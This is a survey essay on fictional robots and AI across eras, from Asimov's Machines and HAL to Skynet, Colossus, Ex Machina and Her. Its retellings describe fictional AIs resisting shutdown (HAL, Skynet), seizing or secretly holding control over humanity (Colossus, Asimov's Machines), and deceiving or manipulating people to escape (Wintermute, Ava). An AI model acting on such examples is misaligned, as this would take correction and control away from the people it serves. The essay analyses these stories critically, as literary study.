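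The humanoids openly use force to guard each individual against every injury, while the Machines guard humanity in general, accept small losses to individuals, and leave people with jobs and the feeling of making their own decisions. Most readers would rather live under the Machines, but Underhill at least knows what has happened to him, whereas Asimov's citizens don't know there is anything to object to. Calvin allows that the best future might be a society of rigid castes, and that the Machines would then lead people there, preferably without telling them. Byerley, the politician from the earlier story "Evidence" (1946), finds this horrible, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" SF Encyclopedia takes Byerley to be a robot himself, so the horror at losing human control may come from a machine.

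In an essay quoted by Aberystwyth University, Asimov wrote that stories about intelligent machines have "only one basic plot", in which people create a machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them. "The Evitable Conflict" follows that plot, but its heroine approves of the machines' dominance.

### Suspicion after 1945

According to SF Encyclopedia, attitudes to robots became more suspicious after 1945 because of the atomic bomb. It cites the two *Astounding* stories of 1947 and a run of killer robots in the 1950s. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), automatic weapons build new models disguised as wounded soldiers and as a child with a teddy bear to get close to their targets. Even Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1956) includes a death involving a robot. Williamson's account of his own motives is good evidence that the bomb influenced him.

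The bomb cannot be the whole explanation, because Theodore Sturgeon published "Killdozer", about a murderous bulldozer, in 1944, a year before Hiroshima. Aberystwyth University blames the war as well as the bomb. Sympathetic robots did not disappear either. The robots in Clifford Simak's *City* stories, most of which appeared between 1944 and 1947, are considerate servants who outlive mankind, and both Simak and Asimov continued to portray robots sympathetically. SF Encyclopedia bases its judgement that most robot stories of the 1950s involve conflict on examples rather than a count, and these include courtroom dramas and boxing matches as well as killings.

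By the late 1950s, robot stories were becoming less fearful again. In Brian Aldiss's "Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958), farm machines learn that people have almost died out, and they quarrel over who should be in charge. When they come across a starving man who orders them to bring him food, they obey at once.

### Gort and Robby

In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space, Klaatu, lands in Washington with a huge robot, Gort. A nervous soldier shoots Klaatu, and Gort melts the army's weapons. At the end, Klaatu explains that his people and their neighbours have built robots like Gort as a police force and given them permanent power to punish aggression. He says Earth can accept the arrangement or be destroyed. In Harry Bates's story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), on which the film is based, the robot turns out to be the visitor's master.

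Gort, like the humanoids, enforces a rule that its makers can no longer withdraw, and both are best described as servile. The film still presents Gort's rule as sensible, because it forbids only violence and because Klaatu's people chose it for themselves. The people of Earth get a much poorer choice, which is to live in peace or be destroyed.

Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), cooks, drives, sews dresses and makes whiskey. SF Encyclopedia describes him as embodying the Three Laws. His owner, Dr Morbius, demonstrates that Robby cannot harm people by ordering him to shoot a visiting officer. Robby seizes up, throwing sparks, until Morbius cancels the order. Near the end, Morbius orders him to kill an invisible monster, and he seizes up again. The monster is a product of Morbius's unconscious mind, so killing it would mean killing Morbius. Like Speedy, Robby stalls when his rules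 conflict, but here the stall also helps the humans learn what the monster is.

### Astro Boy and the claim about Japan

Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, whose Japanese title means "Mighty Atom", began in a boys' magazine in 1952. A scientist whose son has died in a car accident builds a robot copy of him, but sells it to a circus when he realises it will never grow up. A kinder scientist rescues the robot, Atom, who goes to school and uses his strength to protect people. Like Frankenstein's creature, Atom is rejected by his maker, but he does not seek revenge. He is one of the clearest examples of cooperation in this period, because he makes his own moral judgements and keeps helping people who often treat robots badly. Tezuka gave this benevolent robot an atomic engine only seven years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas atomic technology had made Williamson distrust benevolent machines.

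Japanese readers embraced Atom as a robot hero, but Tezuka's comic also contains cruel owners, robots without full rights, and robots that fight back. Commentators still often cite Atom as proof that Japanese fiction is friendlier to robots than Western fiction. They usually explain the difference by religion, saying that Shinto tradition allows objects to have spirits, while Christian tradition reserves the creation of life for God.

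Japan's giant battle robots are weak evidence that Japanese fiction has friendlier robots than Western fiction. SF Encyclopedia notes that human pilots typically operate them, and a piloted machine has no motive of its own. The comparison also leaves out friendly Western robots such as Adam Link and Robbie, whom American readers knew more than ten years before Atom appeared. A fair test would count robots in both countries' magazines by the same rules. Without that count, the claim is plausible for a few famous characters but unproven for Japanese fiction as a whole.

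## Computers that take charge, 1960 to 1979

Čapek's robots could take over the world because there were millions of them. The dangerous machines of the 1960s are usually single computers, too big to chase anyone, and their power comes from the systems people have let them control, such as an air supply or missiles. Real computers were also large. From 1958 the US Air Force watched for enemy bombers with SAGE, a network of computers that filled whole floors of windowless buildings, and businesses and governments were buying large central computers called mainframes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* notes that writers kept imagining advanced computers as huge and mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor.

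In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American attack activates a computerised Soviet doomsday weapon and civilisation ends, according to *Fiction, Computers in*. The weapon has no motive and does exactly what its designers intended. In a 1965 interview, excerpted in The Marginalian's *November 27, 1965* (2013), Kubrick doubted that people could imagine all the ways a nuclear accident might happen. The computer in his next film, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a voice and possibly feelings.

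Some computers in these stories revolt, while others cause harm by following their instructions too literally or under impossible conditions. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether different instructions would have prevented the harm.

### HAL 9000

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery*, which carries two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three scientists in hibernation. In *2001*, the novel Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will fail. Poole replaces the part, but tests find nothing wrong with it. Mission Control consults two computers identical to HAL on Earth and tells the crew to disconnect HAL, but the antenna fails in the middle of the message. When Poole goes outside again, HAL drives a space pod into him. Bowman starts to wake the scientists, and HAL opens the airlocks, killing all three.

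Clarke explains HAL's motives in a short chapter. The mission's real purpose is to follow up evidence of alien intelligence. The three scientists know this, but the planners kept it from Bowman and Poole, who would be on television during the first weeks of the flight, and HAL had to help deceive them. HAL exists to carry out his programme, and hiding the truth gives him something like guilt. The strain causes him to make mistakes and to turn against the radio link through which Earth monitors him. Clarke suggests that HAL might have coped with the strain, "as most men handle their own neuroses", if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. HAL has never slept, so he doesn't know that he could wake up again, and he takes disconnection for death. He decides to remove the crew and finish the mission alone, following orders meant for an extreme emergency.

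In his 1982 sequel, *2010*, Clarke gives a simpler explanation. A space official, Heywood Floyd, writes a secret memo blaming a conflict between the secrecy orders and HAL's basic purpose, to process information "without distortion or concealment". The memo leaves out HAL's fear of disconnection. Floyd is not a neutral witness, since his superiors had overruled his objections to the secrecy. He also got the story from HAL's protective designer, who has erased HAL's memories of the events, and he admits that the motive for the killings is a guess.

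Kubrick explained HAL's breakdown differently. He told Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had an emotional crisis "because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". If Clarke is right, the crew would have survived had the planners let HAL tell Bowman and Poole the truth. With no secret to keep, he probably would have made no errors that led anyone to consider disconnecting him. HAL would then be a servant who broke down because of his orders. If Kubrick is right, the cause was HAL's pride, and changing the secrecy orders might not have helped. The film only hints at the conflict in HAL's orders, for example when he mentions "extremely odd things about this mission", so a viewer who hasn't read the novel has more reason to see him as a rebel.

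One scene in the novel also counts against the reading of HAL as a servant. Bowman orders HAL to hand over control of the hibernation units, and HAL refuses, quoting a rule that puts the computer in charge when the crew are "dead or incapacitated". Bowman is upset, but he is neither dead nor incapacitated. A literal-minded machine would therefore have obeyed him, whereas HAL stretches the rule to get what he wants.

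In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers defences a lawyer might offer for HAL, including insanity, indoctrination and self-defence. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, because Bowman removed the memory units without destroying them. He adds that HAL might be excused for not knowing the difference, and may have believed the whole mission depended on him. Self-defence is a reasonable argument for killing Poole but a weaker one for killing the three scientists, who were unconscious.

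The disconnection scene also makes HAL tragic. He pleads for his life as Bowman removes his higher functions one by one, and finally recites lines from his first demonstration. According to USC's *2001*, man and machine "effectively trade places", since the scene mirrors the earlier scene where HAL silently kills the sleeping crew.

### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear defences. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes how Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and allies with it. When the two governments cut the link between the machines, the machines launch missiles. One hits its target in the Soviet Union,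 and Colossus stops the other. The governments hurriedly restore the link, and the computers merge and take control of the world.

Colossus is, in one sense, following its instructions. Forbin built it to prevent war, and governments cannot start a nuclear war if they no longer control their missiles. At the end of the film, it announces that it has achieved this purpose and will kill anyone who disobeys. Forbin could have instructed it to give up control on request, but he chose not to because a frightened president might have used that instruction to switch it off during a crisis. Sledge made the same mistake with the humanoids, though Forbin had a better reason.

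Colossus also shows signs of rebellion. The encyclopedia credits it with "ambitions of its own", and by the end it also plans to abolish famine and disease, which nobody asked it to do. The Conversation (2024) interprets the machine as a mirror of Forbin's arrogance, which would mean that even its ambition came from him. Over-literal obedience explains the seizure of the missiles well, but not the plans for the rest of human life, so Colossus is a servant that has started to rebel.

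According to the encyclopedia, the film's message is that human idiocy, even at the risk of nuclear war, is better than surrendering our autonomy to machines. But in Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), computers secretly take over, and this is not necessarily a bad thing.

### AM and Proteus

The computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also begins as a weapon. The United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to manage a war too complicated for people. The machines merge into one conscious mind, AM, which kills everyone except four men and a woman. It keeps them alive for 109 years to torture them. When the narrator frees the others by bringing about their deaths, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot kill itself.

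AM's makers told it to kill, so a machine that took its orders too literally might well have exterminated mankind. But a machine that only wanted to finish the war would have killed the five survivors too. AM keeps them alive because it hates people for giving it a mind and nothing to do with it. It can think, but it cannot move about or belong anywhere. AM is clearly a rebel, and a tragic one because its makers created its misery by accident, but Ellison gives readers much more reason to pity the five people.

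In the film *Demon Seed* (1977), based on a novel by Dean Koontz, a computer called Proteus helps find a treatment for leukaemia but refuses to work on mining the seabed because it objects to the damage. It asks its designer, Alex Harris, when he will let it out of its box. When Harris refuses, Proteus takes over his automated house, imprisons his wife, Susan, and forces her to bear a child that will carry its mind.

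Proteus knows what Harris wants and disobeys him. None of its instructions could have been misread as an order to have a child, so better wording would not have helped. Proteus is a rebel even though its refusal to mine the seabed is defensible and its wish for a body is understandable. The film gives it some good arguments, but they do not excuse its rape of Susan.

### How to class these machines

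All four machines count as hostile if the test is whether they kill or imprison people. If a hostile machine must have goals of its own, AM and Proteus qualify, Colossus might, and HAL's classification depends on whether the version is Clarke's or Kubrick's. The hostile share of this small group could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

Machines that obey too literally, without rebelling, are easier to find in comedy. SF Encyclopedia picks out Robert Sheckley's "The Cruel Equations" (1971), in which a guard robot keeps a man out of his own camp because he doesn't know the password. The robot bears him no ill will and would let him in if he gave the password.

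### Machines that simply go wrong

Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) is set in a holiday resort where guests can shoot robot cowboys or sleep with robot saloon girls. Small breakdowns spread through the park, but the managers keep it open. One technician admits that computers designed some of the robots and that nobody knows exactly how they work. Then the robots begin killing guests. A robot gunslinger hunts a man who has already shot it twice, which may suggest revenge, but nothing else in the film does. Aberystwyth University describes the robots as going out of control "for no apparent reason". None of the four motives fits them, so a researcher who sorts stories by motive needs a separate category for malfunction to avoid counting the gunslinger as a rebel because it looks angry.

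In Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), people make ordinary clerical errors, and computers make them impossible to stop. In Aberystwyth University's retelling, a customer disputes a bill for a copy of *Kidnapped*, by Robert Louis Stevenson, and the dispute becomes a criminal case after somebody miscodes a record card. The customer is accused of kidnapping Stevenson and then, since the records show that Stevenson is dead, of murdering him. The authorities eventually accept that he is innocent, but another coding error delays his pardon until after his execution.

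### Helpers and servants

Mike, the computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), is as powerful as any of the dangerous computers. It runs the Moon's telephones, accounts and air supply for the authorities on Earth, and only a repairman, Manuel, knows that it has become conscious. It is lonely and likes practical jokes. When Manuel and his friends ask for help with a revolution, Mike estimates their chances at about one in seven but joins them anyway, partly because the revolution sounds like fun. It invents a human leader for the public to follow and bombards Earth with rocks from a launcher built to ship grain. Mike cooperates with the rebels, but its rocks kill people on Earth. After the war it stops answering Manuel, who never finds out whether his friend is dead.

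In *Silent Running* (1972) the rebel is human. Freeman Lowell, a botanist, looks after the last forests from Earth in domes attached to a spaceship. When the crew is ordered to destroy the forests, he kills his three crewmates. He then reprograms the ship's small drones to plant trees and play poker. At the end, one drone is left alone in the last dome with a watering can. The drones are servile, since they never question the task Lowell gave them, but the final scene invites as much affection as a story about partners would.

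The droids in *Star Wars* (1977) are property. Traders capture C-3PO and R2-D2 and sell them to a farmer, and a barman refuses to let them in. R2-D2 wears a restraining bolt to stop it running away, but it tricks the farmer's nephew, Luke, into removing the bolt and immediately leaves to deliver a message for Princess Leia. It disobeys its new owner only because it is still obeying an earlier order, so servility fits it best, though its courage and stubbornness make it seem like a volunteer.

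Print fiction of this period also portrayed robots favorably, and writers who distrusted computers did not necessarily distrust robots. SF Encyclopedia cites Barrington J. Bayley's *The Soul of the Robot* (1974) and Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) as completing the rehabilitation of robots. In Asimov's story, a robot spends two centuries trying to become human and accepts death to win legal recognition.

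### The ban on thinking machines in *Dune*

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a long crusade, the Butlerian Jihad, destroyed all thinking machines. The name probably refers to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians also banned machinery. Religious law now forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. An old priestess attributes the crusade to human oppression rather than a machine rebellion. She tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

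In Herbert's account, the danger was human dependence on machines that had no desires of their own. People who no longer thought for themselves were at the mercy of whoever owned the machines. Later novels developed the same worry without a ban on the machines. The encyclopedia's survey of computers includes D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which political elites use computers repressively but with good intentions. Dune novels published after Herbert's death turned his story about dependence into a more familiar one about revolt by adding a machine ruler bent on destroying mankind.

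In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people have banned thinking machines but still depend on substitutes for them. Noble families employ Mentats, people trained to calculate like computers. Starship navigators find their way by taking spice, a drug that gives them glimpses of the future. Spice comes from only one planet, and the hero, Paul Atreides, wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply.

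## Wars with machines and machines as friends, 1980 to 1999

In the early 1980s, computers were spreading into homes, schools and arcades, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear missiles ready to launch. Film-makers combined the two in *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984), in which, as in *Colossus*, the American military gives a computer control of its missiles. *The Terminator* came to represent machine rebellion in general, partly because newspapers kept printing pictures from it.

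### Skynet

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, a killing machine disguised as a man arrives in Los Angeles from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son, John, will lead the human resistance against the machines. Skynet, the computer that sent it, never appears on screen. Audiences learn about Skynet from Kyle Reese, a soldier John has sent back to protect his mother. Reese explains, in a passage quoted in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*, that Skynet was a defence network "trusted to run it all". It "got smart", saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese grew up after the war and begins this part of the story with "They say", so he is repeating what other survivors believe. He does not mention anyone trying to switch Skynet off.

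In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah that Skynet took over strategic defence in August 1997 and became self-aware about three weeks later. When its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, Skynet fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies in America. That choice of target looks more like calculation than anger, though Filmsite's *Terminator 2* calls the attack "retaliation against being unplugged". The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* describes it more neutrally as a reaction.

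In Reese's version, Skynet attacks people who, as far as he knows, have done nothing to it. In the sequel it attacks people who are trying to shut it down, much as HAL does. Self-defence might excuse killing the operators, but it cannot excuse three billion deaths or decades of hunting the survivors. Skynet is a rebel in both versions. The sequel raises the possibility that calmer operators could have avoided the war, but neither film gives evidence of what Skynet would have done if left running.

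In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995), a scholar of fiction about nuclear war, suggests that Cameron borrowed the premise from the *Colossus* film. He also sees Skynet as a version of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. He objects to the myth that nuclear weapons have minds of their own because it leaves out the politicians who build up arsenals and the voters who elect them.

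Cameron wanted *Terminator 2* to make people think about nuclear war, and said he was coating the subject in sugar to get them into cinemas. War is inevitable in the first film, but in the second Sarah, John and their Terminator try to prevent it by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. Brians welcomed the change but doubted it would affect audiences much. Sarah's nightmares of a nuclear explosion are horrifying, but most of the film is chases and shootings, which he compared to a video game.

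### A game that nobody can win

*WarGames* begins with a drill in which a missile officer refuses to turn his launch key. The military decides that people are unreliable and gives a computer the job of launching the missiles. A teenager, David Lightman, dials into the computer by accident, thinks it belongs to a games company and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war and starts working out the launch codes it needs to win.

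The officers here, too, consider unplugging the computer. An adviser warns them that the computers in the missile silos would treat the silence as a sign that the base had been destroyed, and would launch. Shutting the machine down is therefore dangerous even though it has no wish to survive. Lightman and the computer's designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then tries every nuclear strategy it knows, finds no winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play."

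The computer in *WarGames* is servile throughout, since it keeps playing games and learning from them, as its designer intended. Unlike Skynet, which becomes dangerous by learning, it becomes safe, largely because it can lose thousands of simulated wars before it fights a real one.

### *The Matrix*

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won. They keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies, while a shared simulation, the Matrix, makes the prisoners believe they are living ordinary lives in 1999. Morpheus, who leads a crew of escaped humans, explains the war to a new recruit, Neo. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, he says that nobody knows who struck first, but that "it was us that scorched the sky". People did this to cut the machines off from solar power, and the machines turned to human bodies instead. Even Morpheus, who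 is fighting the machines, therefore concedes that people helped to bring about their own captivity. The machines' original motive remains unknown.

*Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript* reproduces a scene in which Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation known as the Matrix, tells a prisoner that the machines designed the first version as a perfect world without suffering, but people would not accept it. Smith may be lying to his prisoner. If he is telling the truth, the machines once tried to keep their captives happy, as Williamson's humanoids did, although the humanoids did it for the captives' sake. Smith also confesses that he hates the Matrix, feels imprisoned in it and longs to leave.

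Booker Horror's *The Matrix (1999, dir. The Wachowskis)* interprets the film's machines as modern capitalism, which uses people as cogs and hides this from them with comfortable illusions. Neo's office job, in a tiny cubicle under a boss who resembles Agent Smith, supports this interpretation. If it is right, the machines in the film manage and exploit human workers, reversing the roles in *R.U.R.*

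### Replicants who want more life

In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), artificial people called replicants work and fight in space colonies. Their manufacturer limits them to four years of life in case they develop emotions of their own. A small group escapes to Earth, where their leader, Roy Batty, finds the head of the company, Eldon Tyrell, and asks him for more life. Tyrell says he cannot give it, and Roy kills him. Rick Deckard, a policeman, hunts the group down. In the final fight, Roy saves Deckard from falling off a roof, then dies minutes later as his lifespan ends.

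Like Radius in *R.U.R.*, Roy complains that people gave him too little life, but he shows no interest in ruling anyone. A longer lifespan might have satisfied him, and the audience is clearly meant to pity him. Rachael, another replicant, believes she is human because Tyrell has given her someone else's memories. She and Deckard fall in love.

Scott's film is more sympathetic to artificial people than the novel it adapts, Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). The novel's androids lack empathy, and one of them cuts the legs off a spider to see whether it can still walk.

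### Data's right to refuse

In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the scientist Maddox wants to take the android officer Data apart and learn to build more like him. Data doubts that his memories would survive intact and resigns to avoid the procedure. Maddox argues that Data is the property of Starfleet, the organisation he serves in, and so cannot resign. At the hearing, a fellow officer has to argue Maddox's side and switches Data off to demonstrate that he is a machine. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, replies that thousands of Datas without rights would be a race of slaves. The judge says she does not know whether Data has a soul, but rules that he has the freedom to choose.

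Data promptly refuses the procedure, but he encourages Maddox to continue the research and suggests that he might agree one day. The ruling lets Data serve as a partner, whereas before it his employer could have treated his consent as irrelevant, however willingly he served.

### Weapons that refuse to fight

In the comedy *Short Circuit* (1986), lightning strikes a military robot called Number 5, which wanders off and becomes curious about everything. After accidentally crushing a grasshopper, it learns that nobody can put the insect back together. It realises that it would die too if its makers took it apart, so it refuses to go back. Number 5 is technically a rebel, because it defies its owners for a purpose of its own. Like Skynet in *Terminator 2*, it wants to survive, but it won't kill anyone to do so.

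In *The Iron Giant* (1999), a huge robot from space lands in Maine in 1957 and befriends a boy named Hogarth. The Giant's weapons activate automatically when he sees a gun, but Hogarth tells him that he can choose what to be. A panicking government agent orders a nuclear strike on the Giant that would also destroy the town. The Giant flies up to meet the missile, risking his life to save people who have just been shooting at him.

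### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a much larger partnership. In his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), immensely intelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and artificial worlds of a galactic civilisation. Banks explains how this society works in *A few notes on The Culture*. Nobody exploits conscious machines, because machines too simple to be conscious can do all the tedious work. People and AIs both vote on issues that affect them. Other AIs design the Minds to want to live, to seek experience and to enjoy their own thoughts. Banks does not include obedience among these goals. The few AIs with personality problems can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile.

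Banks thought any intelligent AI would find conquest boring, because a machine that filled the universe with copies of itself would have nothing left to discover. His argument works only for AIs that are curious, and the Culture's AIs are curious partly because their designers made them so.

The partnership is very unequal. Banks writes that ships do not need the humans aboard, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to them. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds where people live. Fetlińska points out in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the protagonists of the novel *Excession* (1996) are machines, and that the human characters are secondary to a plot that the Minds conduct over their heads.

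Like the Culture's Minds, Asimov's Machines govern people who could not govern themselves as well, but the Machines conceal how they do it. The Culture's citizens know that the Minds are in charge, and they can leave. The Minds can leave too, so their staying can fairly be called cooperation, even if they get little from people except company. Banks gave the opposing view to Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, who fights for the Culture's enemies because he distrusts a society run by machines.

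### *Neuromancer*

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* appeared in 1984, the same year as *The Terminator*. Wintermute, an AI in the novel, fits the four motives badly. It belongs to a wealthy family, and the law forbids it to become more intelligent. It recruits Case, a ruined hacker, to help remove its restrictions so that it can merge with another AI, Neuromancer. It manipulates everyone on the team and kills three agents of the police force that enforces the limits.

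The merger succeeds, and when Case asks the new being how things are different now, it replies that they aren't. It has become the entire computer network, and it has found another of its kind in signals from a nearby star system. It has no plans to rule, help or destroy people.

Wintermute is a rebel while it is escaping, but one of the family's founders gave it the compulsion to merge, so it may only be carrying out her design. None of the four motives applies after the merger. Rebellion, servility and cooperation no longer fit because the machine has stopped caring what people do, and it isn't a tragedy because there is no victim.

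### Why large films kept the war

Film scholar Paula Murphy examined more than 50 films and reports in The Conversation that fear of AI stayed remarkably constant while its setting changed, from video games in the 1980s to the internet in the 1990s. In RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, she calls the attempted takeover the most familiar trope in AI film. The evidence that print moved towards partnership is thinner and rests mainly on a few admired works such as Banks's. Other novelists still wrote about war with machines. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels of 1989 and 1990, AIs plot against humanity and secretly use human brains for computing, years before the machines of *The Matrix* used human bodies for power. The narrower question is therefore why the biggest hits about machines in these decades were about wars, when partners such as Data on television and Number 5 in smaller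 films were also popular.

One common explanation for machine villains is that they offend nobody. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* argues that AI, like space aliens, is an easy villain because hating it does not mean condemning a nation or an ideology. Foreign audiences mattered by 1991. According to Filmsite's figures, *Terminator 2* took almost $520 million worldwide, including almost $205 million in the United States, so about 60 percent came from abroad. But Hollywood studios were willing to offend the Soviet Union in 1984, when *Red Dawn* showed Soviet troops invading Colorado. The explanation fits the 1990s better, after the Cold War had ended, but it still does not explain why filmmakers would choose machines over aliens.

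The need for spectacle has stronger support. *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix* each won four Academy Awards, all in technical categories such as sound and visual effects. Brians notes that Cameron wanted a shape-changing villain for the first *Terminator* but could not afford one on a budget of $6.5 million. Brians also watched a young audience in 1984 cheer for the Terminator as it tried to doom the human race, and Cameron said of such villains that "you love to root for the bad guy". These viewers had come to see the machine fight, whatever its motive. Spectacle does not require every machine to be hostile, though. The hero of *Terminator 2* is a friendly Terminator, and the film needs a hostile one mainly to give him an opponent he cannot easily beat.

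A benevolent superintelligence is a harder subject for an action film than a hostile one. Sci-fi Interfaces observes that it could outthink everyone, and that a world in its care might be dull because everything works. A hostile superintelligence poses a different problem, because it ought to win. SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 2* entry complains that commercial pressure for a happy ending leaves the most efficient killing machine ever made unable to kill its target. Banks avoided the first problem by setting his plots at the edges of the Culture, among wars and less fortunate societies, and by letting readers follow the Minds' own conversations. A novelist can write an argument between two starships as a page of dialogue, but a director also has to give the audience something to look at.

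Sequels also continued the stories about war with machines. The heroes of *Terminator 2* appear to prevent the war, and the official novelisation confirms that they do, but *Terminator 3* (2003) brought it back. *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) out-earned the original, taking in more than $700 million. Success encouraged sequels about friendly machines too. *Short Circuit* had one in 1988, *The Next Generation* ran for seven seasons, and Banks kept returning to the Culture, so a series seems to keep whichever kind of machine made it popular.

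## Artificial people, companions and chatbots, 2000 to 2026

When Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* opened in 2001, hardly anyone had held a real conversation with a machine. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. RTÉ notes that machines in films could read and manipulate human emotions decades before real ones began to. Many of the best-known stories of these years are about how people would treat a machine with feelings, and in several the machine has good reason to be angry.

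### Machines with a just grievance

Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which Stanley Kubrick had worked on for years, grew out of a short story by Brian Aldiss. A company builds David, a robot boy who can love. His new mother, Monica, has a son who has been frozen because of an incurable illness. She reads out seven words that make David love her permanently. Then her son recovers, David begins to seem dangerous, and she abandons him in a wood rather than return him to the factory, which would destroy him. He spends the rest of the film, including two thousand years under water and ice, trying to become a real boy so that she will take him back.

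David never takes revenge. His love is servile because his makers installed it, and he suffers because the people who ordered it changed their minds. In the opening scene, a colleague asks the head designer what a person would owe to a robot that really loved them. The designer replies that God created Adam to love Him, which does little to answer the question.

The Cylons of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004) take revenge on the people who built them as workers and soldiers. Forty years after rebelling and withdrawing, they return in human form and kill almost everyone in a nuclear attack, leaving about 50,000 survivors in a fleet of ships. The fleet's commander partly concedes their case, saying that people cannot play God and then wash their hands of what they made. But the human-looking Cylons have also become masters, and have fitted their own robot soldiers with a device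 that stops them thinking for themselves. When one faction removes it, the soldiers open fire on the models that wanted to keep them docile.

The robots in the 1973 film *Westworld* kill for no apparent reason, but those in the 2016 television series have a motive. Guests rape and murder them, and technicians wipe their memories before the next visitors arrive. A software update lets fragments of memory return, and the robots who remember begin to plan. One of them, Maeve, forces two technicians to raise her intelligence, then discovers that somebody programmed her to escape. She boards the train out of the park, as programmed, but gets off to look for her daughter, which may be the first choice she has ever made.

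Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) gives its machine a strong case for rebelling and then makes viewers uneasy about her. Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot kept behind glass, is conscious. During power cuts that she causes, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan intends to build a newer model and erase Ava's mind, and he finds recordings of earlier robots, one of which beat on a door until its arms broke. He reprograms the locks to let her out. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, and that he picked Caleb partly because he had no family or girlfriend. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves the house with Caleb locked inside.

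Ava's wish to escape doesn't require hidden malice, because she is a prisoner whose mind will be erased if she stays. But escape is also the task that Nathan, her maker, set her. He compares her to a rat in a maze with one way out, so in trying to escape she is doing exactly what he wanted to see. A viewer could consider her a servant who passed his test, except that she then kills him.

Ex Machina does not explain why Ava abandons Caleb, who helped her. Perhaps she never felt anything for him and only imitated affection, which the test rewarded. Or she may have reasoned that Caleb, the only living person who knew what she was, could send her back. The first explanation makes her much more frightening, and no scene rules it out. At the end she stands at a busy city junction watching people, as she had told Caleb she wanted to, so at least that wish was sincere.

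### Companions

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), a rubbish-compacting robot alone on an abandoned Earth falls in love with a visiting probe and follows her to the ship where humanity now lives in reclining chairs. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to AI on screen, describes the ship's autopilot, AUTO, as "very HAL-like". Like HAL, AUTO has a red eye and a secret order. The order is never to return to Earth, and AUTO turns on the captain to carry it out. AUTO is still a servant, since a different order would have prevented the trouble, while WALL-E has no orders for this situation and helps out of affection.

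The virtual assistant Samantha in *Her* (2013) is a better companion than most people, until her owner, Theodore, asks how many others she is talking to. She tells him she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other assistants soon leave for an existence that humans cannot share. Samantha outgrows Theodore but never turns against him. The film fits Dihal's argument that a machine capable of meeting people's hopes could also disappoint them.

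Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), would never leave the girl she belongs to. She is an Artificial Friend, a robot that parents buy to keep a teenager company. The girl, Josie, is seriously ill. Klara runs on sunlight and concludes that the Sun can heal people too. She bargains with it, and gives up some of the fluid in her own head to wreck a machine whose smoke hides the Sun. Meanwhile Josie's mother wants Klara to learn to imitate Josie, so that Klara can replace the girl if she dies. Josie recovers and goes to college. Klara ends up in a scrapyard, where she sorts her memories without complaint, leaving readers to resent her treatment on her behalf.

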